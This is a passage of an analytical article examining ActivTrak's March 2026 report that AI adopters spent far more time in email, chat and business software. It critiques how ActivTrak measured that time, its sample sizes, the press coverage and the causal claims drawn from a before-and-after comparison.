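# Time in email, chat and business software after AI adoption: the ActivTrak figures of March 2026

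## What ActivTrak reported in March 2026

ActivTrak is a software company in Austin, Texas, that helps employers monitor how their staff use computers. Its program runs on employees' machines and records which applications and websites they use, and for how long. On 11 March 2026 the company released the latest edition of its yearly report, *State of the Workplace*. ActivTrak found that after workers started using AI tools such as ChatGPT, their time in email about doubled, their time in chat and messaging more than doubled, and their time in business-management software, which includes human-resources and accounting tools, nearly doubled. It found no type of software in which people spent less time.

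ActivTrak concluded that AI does not reduce workloads, though many people had expected it to take over routine correspondence and paperwork and give workers some time back. How far the figures support that conclusion depends on what the company measured and which people it included. The before-and-after comparison covers 10,584 people. Much of the press coverage gave the number as 164,000, which is the size of a different, much larger group in the same report.

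### The company and its interest in the subject

ActivTrak describes its business as "workforce intelligence", while Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, calls it a "workplace surveillance company". Its customers are employers, who use it to see which applications and websites their staff use, how many hours people work, and whether they keep to schedules and location policies. At the end of 2025, ActivTrak had more than a million users and a new investment from the firm Francisco Partners, and its revenue had grown 26% that year.

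The company also sells a paid add-on, AI Insights, to measure how AI affects work. It announced the add-on on 8 April 2026, four weeks after the report came out, and began selling early access on 29 May. According to ActivTrak's *Release Notes* (2026), the add-on sorts each employee into a stage of "AI adoption maturity", compares those stages with productivity measures, and flags AI tools that the employer has not approved.

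The report and the product are part of the same sales effort. When ActivTrak (2026) announced AI Insights, it cited the report's finding that the average organisation had gone from two AI tools to seven, and added that most "cannot measure whether that investment is paying off". In the report, the company named this problem the "AI Measurement Gap" and called closing it the central leadership challenge of 2026. *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026), a blog post, presents the email and chat figures and then advertises the coming dashboard. Altemus manages ActivTrak's research division, the Productivity Lab, whose head, Gabriela Mauch, is also the company's chief customer officer.

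ActivTrak earns money when employers believe that AI is changing work in ways they cannot see. This is a reason to treat its results with care, but it does not obviously bias them towards bad news about AI. In mid-2026, Altemus (2026) reported in *Moving Beyond the Hype* that the deepest AI users had shorter workdays than moderate users (6 hours 46 minutes against 7 hours 5 minutes) and presented this as a sign of real time savings. By late October, the company's headline was *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (ActivTrak, 2026). The two analyses used different sets of employees, so both results could be true. Either result gives employers a reason to buy measurement software. If ActivTrak's commercial interest favours any result, it is probably a large and surprising effect in either direction. ActivTrak owns the underlying data, and outsiders have only its summary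 figures.

### The category figures

ActivTrak assigns each application and website to a category and adds up the time people spend in each one. For workers who adopted AI, it compared the 180 days before adoption with the 180 days after. Adoption is the point at which the company counts a worker as having started to use AI tools. ActivTrak's press release of 11 March, *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), names three categories and gives a range for the rest.

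| Category | Change after AI adoption | Time after, as a multiple of time before |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest rise (category not named) | +27% | 1.27 |
| Business management | +94% | 1.94 |
| Email | +104% | 2.04 |
| Chat and messaging | +145% | 2.45 |
| Largest rise (category not named) | +346% | 4.46 |

A rise of 145% means the new amount is 2.45 times the old one. The multiples are useful because such a rise is easy to misread as 1.45 times the old amount.

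ActivTrak does not name the categories at the two ends of the range in either its press release or its full report, *2026 State of the Workplace* (cover title *The Rise of Amplified Work*). The 346% figure is unlikely to be for AI tools, since a worker who has not yet adopted AI should have almost no AI time to multiply. The company also does not define "business management". The examples of human-resources and accounting software come from a Wall Street Journal article, "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense", which Cal Newport quotes in his post *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*

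A more serious gap is that ActivTrak published these changes only as percentages, so readers can't tell how many minutes they represent. A doubling of time in email would add 10 minutes a day for people who had spent 10 minutes on it, and an hour and a half for people who had spent 90.

The before-and-after table in ActivTrak (2026) lists "collaboration time" at +5%, alongside email, chat and business management, although the smallest rise should be 27%. The company's glossary defines collaboration as work time in tools such as meeting software and chat and messaging applications. If time in meetings did not change, chat must have made up only about 3% of collaboration time to begin with (0.05 ÷ 1.45) for a 145% rise in chat to lift the total by 5%. That share seems very low. If time in meeting software also rose by at least 27%, a 5% rise in the total is impossible for the same people, measured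 in the same way. ActivTrak does not explain the difference, but it probably calculated the collaboration figure by another method or took it from another group of workers.

ActivTrak is also inconsistent about whether time rose in every category. In the body of the press release, it says AI amplifies activity "across nearly every category measured", but in the key findings further down the same page, it says time increased in "every measured work category". The full report repeats the stronger wording and has "None" in the row for activities that decreased. The weaker wording may allow for the fall in focused time. Newport reads the results that way and calls deep work the one category that AI did not intensify. But ActivTrak's glossary defines focused time as work time on a single task, free of interruptions, shifts of attention and collaborative activities. This excludes time in chat,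 as well as time in other software when people keep switching back and forth. Focused time is therefore not a software category, and it can fall while time in every software category rises.

### Two groups of workers

Most of the report rests on what this reference calls the full panel. The category figures come from the much smaller adopter sample.

| | Full panel | Adopter sample |
|---|---|---|
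| People | 163,638 | 10,584 |
| Organisations | 1,111 | 376 |
| Period | January 2023 to December 2025 | 180 days before and 180 days after AI adoption |
| Findings | Average workday 2% shorter; productive time up 5%; collaboration time up 34%; 80% of employees using AI tools | Email up 104%; chat and messaging up 145%; business management up 94%; all categories up between 27% and 346% |

ActivTrak describes the adopter sample as a subset. It has more than ten thousand people, about 6% as many as the full panel, from about a third as many organisations. That is large enough for most statistical purposes. The sample's makeup is a bigger concern than its size, because ActivTrak's methodology note gives no jobs, industries or calendar dates for these people.

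AI users' daily focused time fell by 9%, or 23 minutes, while non-users' focused time hardly changed. This is the finding most often quoted with the email figure. By ActivTrak's own rule, it comes from the full panel, because only the category figures carry the footnote about the adopter sample. A reader would naturally take it as part of the same before-and-after comparison, since the press release reports it directly after the email and chat figures. ActivTrak also compares AI users with non-users on focused time, but gives no such comparison for email, chat or business software.

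Across the full panel, AI tools took up 0.8% of total computer time, up from 0.1%. Among AI users, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in them. The panel's figures imply roughly seven hours a day at the screen, so 0.8% is a little over three minutes. ActivTrak does not give the equivalent figure for the adopter sample, so the people whose email time doubled may have been using AI for two minutes a day or for an hour. An hour would make it much more plausible that AI caused the doubling.

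It is unclear who counts as an AI user. In the March report, 80% of employees used AI tools. In August the company's chief executive, Farris (2026), called AI users "a minority" in *ActivTrak CEO*, at 43% of 120,620 employees whom the company had followed from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. AI use is very unlikely to have halved in that time. The two analyses cover different employees and may use different time windows or definitions, but Farris does not mention the earlier number. The adopter sample also depends on how strictly users are defined, since it could include people who opened ChatGPT once out of curiosity or only those who had changed how they work.

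### How the press reported it

Coverage confused the two groups almost immediately. On 12 March, Small (2026), in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*, attributed the jump in email and chat time to "an analysis of 164,000 workers". Landymore's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* made the error explicitly, saying that ActivTrak had analysed the activity of over 164,000 workers for 180 days before and after they started using AI. ForkLog's *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption* makes the same mistake and also includes the full panel's 443 million hours. Newport considered the study notable for its before-and-after tracking, which he also attributed to the 164,000 workers.

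This cannot be right, even on ActivTrak's own numbers. If 80% of employees use AI tools, about a fifth do not, and people who have never adopted AI have no before and after to compare. The merged version makes the evidence look about fifteen times larger than it is. It also encourages readers to assume that the same people experienced both the doubled email time and the 2% shorter workday.

ActivTrak's press release made this mistake easy. It opens with the 443 million hours and the 163,638 employees, and mentions the 10,584 only in a footnote at the bottom, below the company's description of itself. Small, Landymore and Newport all cite the Wall Street Journal, so their agreement on the 164,000 does not make that figure more credible.

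Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, correctly gives the sample as 10,584 users over the 180 days before and 180 days after adoption, but misdescribes what ActivTrak measured. Burleigh writes that time rose across "every job responsibility" and that workers spent up to 346% more time on "their daily tasks". ActivTrak measured time by type of software. Handling a customer's complaint may involve email, chat and a billing system, so the category totals cannot show whether the complaint took longer to resolve. The 346% increase was in one unnamed category, not in daily tasks in general.

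Burleigh also wrote that employees had sacrificed deep-thinking time to fit in these longer routine tasks, citing a 9% fall in the length of the average focused session. That figure covers the whole panel, including people who never used an AI tool, and is separate from the 9% fall in AI users' daily focused time. The panel's average session fell from 14 minutes 23 seconds in 2023 to 13 minutes 7 seconds in 2025.

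Two statements by ActivTrak's own staff do not match its report. In the blog post on the 443 million hours, Altemus wrote that the share of employees using AI had jumped "from 52% in 2023" to 80%. The starting figure in the report is 53%, and 52% is the size of the relative increase. Mauch's remark to the Wall Street Journal, which both Small and Landymore repeat, is harder to reconcile with the report. Mauch said that AI does create efficiency, but that the capacity it frees up "immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". ActivTrak had written in the report that there was "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time".

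## What counts as time in email, chat and business software

ActivTrak's email figure is the total time that an email program or webmail page was the window in use on someone's computer. The chat and business-management figures work the same way. How to interpret a doubling in any of these totals depends on the rules for which minutes count. This section takes those rules from ActivTrak's online help pages for customers. Employers can change many of them, and ActivTrak changed at least one during the three years its report covers.

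### From the screen to the record

ActivTrak's program records mouse movements, clicks and key presses in the active window, but not which keys people press. For each activity, ActivTrak stores the start time, the duration, a short description and the name of the program. Employers get the window's title and the full web address only with a paid add-on or an extra setting. The raw record of someone answering an email is therefore little more than "Outlook, from 10:04, six minutes".

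ActivTrak counts time in only one window at a time. An inbox open on a second monitor adds nothing to email time while the user types in a spreadsheet. Since June 2024, the same rule has applied across devices. When someone works on two computers, ActivTrak ends the activity on one as soon as it detects newer activity on the other. Before then, both computers could log time for the same minute. The change came in the middle of the period the report's data covers, but on its own it should have lowered recorded time, so it is a poor explanation for a rise.

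ActivTrak counts time as "active" while the employee types or clicks. People also read and listen, so it keeps counting for a while after input stops. According to ActivTrak's *Glossary*, the first two minutes without input still count as active by default, the next three count as "passive", and after five minutes the employee is "inactive" and recording stops. In an example in *Active Time and Passive Time*, however, a woman listening to a Zoom meeting gets two active minutes and then five passive ones, and becomes inactive only after seven. The five-minute limit is probably right, since breaks also start at five minutes in ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary*.

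ActivTrak assigns passive time to whatever activity came just before it. If someone stops typing in Gmail and turns round to talk to a colleague, the first few minutes of the conversation count as email. ActivTrak says it "cannot determine exactly what they are doing" during passive time, and gives this as the reason for the cut-off. It adds active and passive time together on the dashboard where employers look up category totals.

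Employers can change the cut-off or remove it. A change affects only later recordings, so an employer that raised the cut-off from 5 minutes to 30 would see recorded time go up in most categories without anyone working differently. This could distort a before-and-after comparison, but only if many of the 376 companies in the adopter sample had raised or removed the cut-off around the time their workers took up AI. That seems unlikely, and counting longer pauses would hardly double anyone's email time by itself.

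### How an application gets its category

According to ActivTrak's *Activity Classification*, the category of an application or website comes from the first of these that applies:

1. A group rule, which an employer sets for one team. A social media site can be productive for marketing managers and unproductive for engineers.
2. A manual choice, which an administrator makes for a particular application or website.
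3. A custom rule, which covers every web address that fits a pattern.
4. Automatic classification, which ActivTrak bases on anonymised data from its customers, along with information about common roles and industries.

ActivTrak says its automatic method covers over 90% of activity time, so ActivTrak itself probably assigned the labels for most of the time in the category figures.

ActivTrak assigns each label to an application or website, regardless of what people do there. In a browser, it uses the web address, so Gmail in one tab counts as email while the next tab may count as something else. Microsoft Teams is harder to classify because it combines chat, video calls and shared files. A Teams call and a Teams chat would normally get the same label. If that label is "Chat & Messaging", some of the 145% rise in chat could come from video calls.

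It is even less clear what "business management" contains. The Wall Street Journal gave accounting software as an example, but ActivTrak's *Configuration Guide* names "Accounting" as a separate default category, and also mentions "Banking & Finance" and "Payment Processing & Sales". ActivTrak's researchers may have merged several categories for the report. Employers can also rename categories and create their own, so combining data from 376 companies must have required matching their categories.

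Changing an application's label moves all of its time from one total to another. Suppose the workers at a firm spend 20 minutes a day in Outlook, both before and after they adopt AI. They also use a customer help desk that works much like a shared inbox, and their time there rises from 40 minutes a day to 60. If the help desk is labeled "Customer Service", the firm's email time stays at 20 minutes. If an administrator changes the label to "Email", the firm's email time is 60 minutes before AI adoption and 80 after, a rise of 33%.

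In this example both periods use the new label, because a manual choice applies to all past and future use. The same is true when an employer changes a custom rule. Relabelling an application halfway through a before-and-after comparison therefore does not by itself create a jump.

New applications may not get the same protection. Time in an application with no productivity label is "undefined" until an employer or ActivTrak classifies it. ActivTrak promises to update past records for manual choices and custom rules, but doesn't promise this for automatic classification. If the earlier time stays unlabelled, a category can grow just because ActivTrak has started to recognise a program. For example, ActivTrak (2023) announced automatic detection of AI tools on 14 November 2023, more than ten months into the period the report covers.

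None of this is likely to explain a doubling of time in email. Most office email goes through a few well-known programs, such as Outlook and Gmail, which ActivTrak had surely classified long before 2023. Chat is similar, apart from the problem with Teams. Business management is a vaguer category with many more products, so changes in labelling could affect its total more.

### Why an hour of email can count as focused time

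Besides a category, each application has a second label: productive, unproductive or undefined. Productive time is all the time in applications and websites that count as work-related, regardless of what anyone gets done there. ActivTrak divides it into three parts:

**productive time = focused time + collaboration time + multitasking time**

By default, collaboration time covers only the "Chat & Messaging" and "Meeting Software" categories. Employers can add others, according to ActivTrak's *Insights Configuration*, and ActivTrak then recalculates past figures too.

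ActivTrak measures multitasking time from what it calls attention shifts. By default, it counts a shift when someone uses more than two applications or websites within a minute, for example by moving from email to PowerPoint to Slack. A separate limit of four "screen views" a minute applies to people who flip between documents in the same program. (ActivTrak's example is opening four or more presentations, so reaching the limit may be enough.) The three minutes after each shift count as multitasking, on the theory that attention lingers on the previous task. The last activity in that window can contribute at most 60 seconds. Time in chat and meeting software still counts as collaboration, even when someone is switching rapidly.

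Focused time is the productive time that is left. Email is not one of the two collaboration categories, so half an hour in an inbox without switching to other programs counts as half an hour of focused time, just as half an hour of writing a report does. Opening several messages in quick succession might exceed the limit on screen views, but working steadily through a long thread would not.

This makes focused time a poor stand-in for "deep work", Newport's term for demanding work without distraction. An employee who spends all morning clearing an inbox can log a lot of focused time, while two engineers who spend the same morning solving a hard design problem over Slack log none. Focused time also seems to have no minimum length, since ActivTrak counts any consecutive minutes without attention shifts. Yet ActivTrak tells customers that high-quality work needs at least 20 minutes of uninterrupted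 focus, longer than the full panel's average focused session of about 13 minutes.

ActivTrak also divides productive time in a way that better reflects the value of the work. Managers choose the categories central to a team's job, and time in these counts as "core" activity. ActivTrak gives email as an example of non-core activity, but includes it among the usual core categories for customer support agents. A software developer's half hour of email could easily be both focused and non-core.

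The email rule affects how to read two of the report's other findings. On default settings, the 34% rise in collaboration time across the full panel includes no email. AI users' daily focused time fell by 23 minutes, but if they also spent more uninterrupted time in email, which would count toward that total, their focused time in other software must have fallen by more than 23 minutes.

### Two hours of a bookkeeper's morning

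Suppose a bookkeeper spends from 10 o'clock until noon sorting out one disputed invoice. The employer uses ActivTrak's default settings and has classified an AI chatbot as a productive tool.

| Time | What the bookkeeper does | Category | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:30 | Reads and answers an email thread | Email, 30 min | Focused, 30 min |
| 10:30–10:45 | Asks colleagues about it in a Teams chat | Chat, 15 min | Collaboration, 15 min |
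| 10:45–11:15 | Checks payments in the accounting system | Accounting, 30 min | Focused, 30 min |
| 11:15–11:35 | Talks to the customer on a desk phone, with the accounting system still on screen | Accounting, 5 min; nothing for 15 min | Focused, 5 min; nothing for 15 min |
| 11:35–11:50 | Works out a reply with the chatbot | AI tools, 15 min | Focused, 15 min |
| 11:50–12:00 | Switches rapidly between email, the accounting system and the chatbot | Email, 4 min; accounting, 3 min; AI tools, 3 min | Multitasking, 10 min |

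ActivTrak would record 105 of the 120 minutes: 34 in email, 15 in chat, 38 in accounting and 18 in AI tools. Divided the other way, the same minutes are 80 of focused time, 15 of collaboration and 10 of multitasking. The bookkeeper spent at least 65 minutes communicating by email, chat and phone, but ActivTrak would count only the Teams chat as collaboration.

The phone call is recorded least accurately. ActivTrak counts its first five minutes as focused work in the accounting system, which nobody was using, and leaves out the other fifteen. If the call had been on the bookkeeper's calendar, ActivTrak could have filled the gap with an "offline meeting", which counts towards a broader total called work time but not towards productive time or any software category.

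The result also depends on the employer's settings, even if the bookkeeper does exactly the same work. If the employer had never classified the chatbot, the 18 minutes spent in it would count as undefined, and productive time would drop from 105 minutes to 87. If the employer had added email to the collaboration categories, the first half hour would count as collaboration instead of focused time.

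### AI inside the inbox, and other hard cases

AI assistants are increasingly built into email programs, as Copilot is in Outlook and Gemini is in Gmail. Someone who asks Copilot to draft a reply is still in Outlook, so the time counts as email. On 29 May 2026, more than two months after the report came out, ActivTrak (2026) described measurement of built-in AI as "coming soon", so the report's figures for AI tools almost certainly leave it out. A worker who had used Copilot in Outlook every day for a year could therefore appear to have adopted AI only when they first opened ChatGPT.

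ActivTrak has since added a way to detect built-in AI. The feature requires a recent version of ActivTrak's Windows program and a browser extension, and it covers only websites on a published list. This suggests that Copilot in the desktop version of Outlook still counts only as email.

Drafting a message in a separate chatbot has the opposite effect. A reply that takes 12 minutes to write in Outlook might instead take four minutes of prompting and reading in the chatbot, then three minutes in Outlook to paste and correct the text. Email time falls from 12 minutes to three, and the other four count as time in AI tools. If people sent and received the same mail as before, using a chatbot this way should reduce their email time, which makes the reported 104% rise more surprising. The adopters may have been handling more or longer messages, or the rise may have come from something unrelated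 to AI.

Using a chatbot in a separate window can also change how ActivTrak classifies the time. If the writer moves between the chatbot, the email and a spreadsheet within a minute, ActivTrak counts an attention shift, even though the writer is using all three for the same reply. A colleague who gets the same help from Copilot without leaving Outlook may stay in focused time. Some of the fall in AI users' focused time could therefore come from having the AI tool in a separate window, though we can't estimate how much from ActivTrak's published figures.

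Leaving an inbox open while reading can cause email time to be overcounted or undercounted. If someone reads a paper contract for half an hour while the inbox is the active window, the first five minutes count as email, or the whole half hour if they nudge the mouse every four minutes. If someone studies a long message without scrolling, the time after the fifth minute isn't counted. These errors should be roughly the same before and after AI adoption, unless people's reading habits changed.

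Email on a phone is a bigger gap. ActivTrak describes monitoring programs for computers running Windows, macOS and ChromeOS, so it would normally not record a reply sent from a phone. If workers began answering email on their computers because they used the chatbot there, their recorded email time would rise even if they handled no more email than before. Nobody outside ActivTrak can check how often this happened, and it would have to be very common to account for much of a doubling.

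Time spent in email, however accurately recorded, does not show the number of messages. An hour could go to one careful answer to a client or to forty one-line acknowledgements. ActivTrak can connect to Outlook and Google calendars to collect the titles, lengths and attendees of events, but it lists no similar connection to email. Dividing email time into active and passive time does not separate writing from reading either, because scrolling through a message counts as active.

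The totals also don't show who caused the work. If a manager starts using AI to write longer messages, ActivTrak records the extra reading time under each recipient. If some recipients first opened ChatGPT in the same month, ActivTrak's comparison would count that time as a change that followed their own adoption of AI, even though the manager's adoption caused it.

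## What a before-and-after comparison of AI adopters can show

A manager's longer emails are only one of many things that can change during the year in which somebody starts using AI. Suppose a worker first uses ChatGPT on 1 July 2024. ActivTrak compares the worker's time in email over the 180 days before that date with their time over the 180 days after it. It does the same for the other adopters and the other categories, counting from each person's own starting date. (This takes adoption to mean first recorded use, which is the natural reading, though ActivTrak has not published its rule.)

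The main strength of this design is that it compares each person with themselves. A salesperson may spend five times as long in email as a machinist, and may also be more likely to use ChatGPT. If ActivTrak had compared AI users with non-users, that difference between jobs would have looked like an effect of AI. Following the same person for a year removes the difference, along with the effect of anything else about them that stays the same all year, such as a habit of answering every message immediately.

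The weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that the effects of anything else that changed around the same time get attributed to AI. Newport praised the 180-day tracking for "providing clear insight into what changed", which is fair. But ActivTrak also wrote, "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." That is a claim about causes, and to support it ActivTrak would need to know how much time the same people would have spent in email if they had never started using AI. The company also wrote that "high-performing employees are adopting it and doing more". If that is true, it makes the problem worse, because high performers are the most likely to take on bigger jobs with or without AI.

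### What else could have changed

ActivTrak does not explain in its public summaries how its researchers handled any of the causes below, so these are only possibilities. Each would affect the three categories differently.

| What changed around the time of adoption | Email | Chat and messaging | Business management |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promotion or new job | Up sharply for a new manager | Up sharply for a new manager | Up, from approvals, budgets and staff records |
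| The end of a new hire's first months | Up, as clients and projects arrive | Up less, since beginners already ask many questions | Mixed: less onboarding paperwork, more of the job's own systems |
| A move to more computer-based work | Up | Up | Up, like nearly every other category |
| A company-wide software rollout | Down if chat replaces it | Up sharply if the new software is Teams or Slack | Up sharply if it is an accounting or personnel system |
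| The season | Slightly up or down | Slightly up or down | Larger swings around year-end and tax deadlines |
| Monitoring that began partway through the "before" period | Up | Up by the same multiple | Up by the same multiple |

Promotions fit the pattern well. A new manager writes more email, answers more chat messages, approves more expenses and may try ChatGPT for the first time to cope with it all. But there would have to be an implausible number of them. If a fifth of the adopters had changed jobs and everyone else's email time had stayed flat, the job-changers' email time would have had to rise to about six times its old level to produce an average rise of 104%. (This assumes that everyone started with the same amount.)

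New hires could matter more, because they are probably common among people trying AI tools. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's records for the workplace version of ChatGPT, found that early-career workers send it many more messages than senior employees do. Someone in their first six months at a company may spend much of the time training and shadowing colleagues before taking on a full load. If they also started using ChatGPT when their workload grew, the whole increase would count as a change after AI adoption.

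A move to a more computer-based job is the simplest way for time in every category to rise at once. ActivTrak lists construction among the industries in its data, and a site supervisor who becomes a project coordinator will spend more time in almost any program. They may also have had little reason to use a chatbot before the move. Few workers change jobs this way in a given year, though, so such moves could probably account for only a small part of the average increase.

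A software rollout is different because it affects many people at once. The adopter sample averages only 28 people per company, but ActivTrak hasn't said how evenly they are spread, so a few large employers could account for much of the sample. Companies also strongly influence who uses AI. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, found that people's employer predicted their use of Microsoft's Copilot better than either their industry or their earlier work habits did. A company that moves everyone to Microsoft 365 might introduce Teams and an AI assistant in the same month, and chat time would then jump after "AI adoption" mostly because of Teams.

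The effect of seasons is easier to estimate. The two periods together cover almost a full year, so they always fall in different parts of the year. For someone who adopted AI in early July, ActivTrak compares winter and spring with summer and autumn. According to ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* (2025), the previous edition of the report, the average workday in 2024 ranged from 8 hours 35 minutes in February and October to 9 hours in August and December. That difference is about 5%, far smaller than a doubling. Time in accounting software must vary more with the seasons, but even that effect would largely cancel out if people adopted AI at different times of year.

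Workplace chat in general also grew too slowly to explain much of the 145% rise in adopters' chat time. Across the full panel, collaboration time rose 34% from 2023 to 2025, or 7% to 8% every six months, though chat may have grown faster than meetings within that total.

Monitoring that began late could have a much larger effect. Suppose an employer installs ActivTrak 90 days before a worker first opens ChatGPT. The "before" period then contains only half the records it should. If the researchers compared total minutes, a worker who spent a steady 30 minutes on email each working day would appear to go from 1,800 minutes (about 60 recorded days) to 3,600 (about 120), a 100% rise with no change in behaviour. Someone who joined the company or returned from long leave during the "before" period would also show a false rise.

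Dividing by the number of days on which the person was active removes this error. ActivTrak does that for AI minutes in the dashboards it now sells, and its researchers may well have done it here. But if half the "before" records were missing on average, the true multiples would be half the published ones: email up 2%, business management down 3% and chat up about 22%, with the smallest unnamed category down 36%. Those figures look more like a normal year in an office than the published ones do, though that isn't evidence that ActivTrak made the mistake. The error is the only cause in the table that could easily double email time on its own. ActivTrak could settle the matter by stating how it calculated its averages.

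More email could also lead people to adopt AI, since someone who suddenly has twice as much of it may open ChatGPT to get through it. Email time would then start to climb before adoption, and a month-by-month chart would show this. Dillon and colleagues published monthly estimates of this kind for Copilot. ActivTrak published only the percentage change between two six-month periods, so readers can't tell whether email time jumped when people adopted AI or had already been rising for months.

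### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

The usual remedy is to find similar workers who did not adopt AI, measure how their time changed over the same months, and subtract that change. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers for minutes of email a day:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 30 | 61 | +31 |
| Similar non-adopters | 30 | 50 | +20 |
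| Estimated effect of AI | | | +11 |

A before-and-after comparison of the adopters alone would give a rise of 103%, almost the same as ActivTrak's email figure. But people who never touched an AI tool went up by 20 minutes over the same months, so the adopters would probably have gone up by about 20 minutes anyway. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 11 minutes, not 31:

**(61 − 30) − (50 − 30) = 11**

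Put another way, adopters spent 61 minutes in email when one would have expected 50, so AI raised their email time by 22%.

The correction can also make the estimated effect larger. If the non-adopters' email time had fallen from 30 minutes to 25, the estimate would be 36 minutes, more than the simple comparison gives.

The 11-minute estimate depends on the assumption that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If a larger share of adopters than non-adopters were about to become managers, some of the 11 minutes would come from promotions. The estimate can also be too low. If non-adopters receive longer, AI-written emails from colleagues who adopted AI, then AI caused part of their 20-minute rise too, and subtracting all of it removes some of AI's effect. Researchers can partly check the assumption by seeing whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in the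 months before adoption.

A better solution is to choose the adopters at random. In the Copilot trial, about half of 7,137 workers received access by lottery, so promotions and new hires should be about equally common in both groups. Dillon and colleagues subtracted the change among control workers at the same firm to account for software rollouts, and adjusted for the calendar month to account for seasonal changes. By this comparison, the workers who received the tool spent less time on email.

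Even a partial correction can shrink a before-and-after result a great deal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output. The number of code changes each developer submitted rose by about 36% when they adopted AI. Adjusting for the calendar month, and so for whatever was affecting all the developers at that time, reduced the increase to about 15%. Nobody knows whether ActivTrak's figures would shrink by a similar proportion, but a company-wide push to get more done could raise both AI use and email.

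ActivTrak published no figures for non-users' time in email, chat or business software, although it seems to have had suitable comparison groups. If 80% of the full panel used AI, about 33,000 employees did not, and workers who adopted AI in 2025 could have served as a comparison group for those who adopted it in 2023. Since August 2026, ActivTrak has sold a dashboard that compares AI users with a baseline of non-users. It covers the length of the workday, focused time, core activities and how fully people meet their productivity goals, but does not cover email or chat. It also compares the groups' levels rather than their changes over time, so it is not a difference-in-differences analysis.

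The puzzling 5% rise in collaboration time gives one hint of what a comparison might find. If that figure does describe the adopters, their collaboration time grew no faster than the 7% or 8% that the full panel's trend would predict for six months. The change attributable to AI would then be roughly zero.

### Focused time among users and non-users

ActivTrak compared users with non-users on only one measure, focused time. Focused time fell by 23 minutes a day (9%) among AI users, while there was "virtually no change for non-users". The figures for users imply a fall from about four and a quarter hours a day to a little under four.

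Comparing the change in focus time among AI users with the change among non-users is a rough difference-in-differences. AI users' focus time changed by 23 minutes and non-users' barely changed, so the difference is almost 23 minutes. This is better evidence than the email figure because a busy season or a change in how ActivTrak measures focus should have affected non-users too. A general decline in people's ability to concentrate is an unlikely explanation for the same reason.

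A before-and-after comparison of AI adopters does not account for differences between the kinds of people who use AI and those who don't. *How Organizations Use AI* found that marketing and communications staff send more messages to ChatGPT than executives do. It also found that American public companies that had bought the workplace version were larger than those that hadn't, and spent relatively more on research and on sales and administration. If marketing jobs became more fragmented over these years while jobs in a warehouse office did not, AI users would have lost focused time even without AI.

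ActivTrak's older figures suggest that AI users and non-users differed, and that the make-up of the user group was changing. In its 2025 report, ActivTrak found that AI users had 27 minutes less focused time a day than non-users, 17 minutes more collaboration and 8 minutes more multitasking. Their workdays were 8 minutes longer, but that gap had once been more than an hour. Over the same period, the share of employees using AI roughly doubled to 58%. The gap most likely shrank because the earliest users worked unusually long days and more typical colleagues joined them later. If so, a change in the average for AI users can partly reflect who has joined the group.

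The same caution applies to the mid-2026 update, in which Altemus reported that AI users had 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day, against 6 hours 17 minutes for non-users. Altemus called this a "clear, persistent correlation" and argued that three quarters of a steady gap proved the efficiency gains were structural. But the gap would also be steady if people in busier desk jobs were more likely to use AI and AI had no effect on their productive time.

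The 23-minute fall is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2026 report. Across the full panel, focused time fell by only 4 minutes between 2023 and 2025. If 80% of employees had lost 23 minutes and the others none, the average would have fallen by about 18. A change in who counts as a user could explain the difference, but only if users in 2023 had about 50 minutes more focused time than non-users. In ActivTrak's 2025 report, users had much less focused time than non-users. The 9% figure may cover a different period, or only people the company could track throughout. ActivTrak does not state the period, so it is hard to know how reliable the comparison is.

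Uninterrupted email counts as focused time, so a fall in focused time would not confirm that AI doubled time in email, even if the fall is taken at face value.

### A few minutes of AI a day

Another way to test the causal claim is to look at how much people use AI. In the full panel, 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. That is less than about five minutes of an average workday of 8 hours 44 minutes, or closer to four minutes counting only screen time.

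If the adopter sample is similar, most of its members use AI for less than five minutes a day. Suppose one of them goes from 30 minutes of email a day to 61. For AI to account for the increase, each minute of use would have to produce more than six extra minutes of email, not counting any extra time in chat and business software. Even at nearly 10 minutes of use a day, the average in ActivTrak's 2025 report, each minute would have to produce about three. Altemus put the two findings under the same heading, "Most employees barely use or save time with AI", but did not explain how such light use could have such a large effect.

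The best counterargument is that a short prompt can lead to a lot of correspondence. A recruiter might spend two minutes getting ChatGPT to draft an invitation, send it to 40 candidates and spend the next three days answering their replies. AI would have caused those three days of correspondence only if the recruiter would not have written the invitation otherwise. This surely happens, but to explain the average, it would have to happen to a large share of adopters, most weeks, for six months.

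ActivTrak could test whether AI causes the extra email by dividing adopters by how much they use it. If it does, people who use AI for an hour a day should generally show a much bigger rise than people who use it for two minutes. If both groups show the same doubling, something else is probably responsible. The company groups users this way for other purposes but hasn't published changes in email or chat for each group. It reported that employees who spend 7–10% of their hours in AI tools have the highest "productivity" of any group, at 95%. But the average across the full panel, apparently on the same measure, is also 95%, so heavier use seems to make very little difference to it.

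The recorded minutes may also be too low, because they almost certainly leave out Copilot in Outlook and other built-in AI. ActivTrak found that Microsoft's AI tools had the most users but ChatGPT dominated the hours, as one would expect if a lot of Copilot use takes place inside Word, Outlook and Teams. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, found that people's goals leaned towards gathering information, financial work and administrative tasks, work that might well lead to more time in email and business software.

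So the true figure could be well above five minutes for some workers, which would make a large effect on email easier to believe. But uncounted use also weakens the comparison, because for anyone who already relied on Copilot in Outlook, it measures what happened after they added a second AI tool.

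## How every category could rise while the workday shortened

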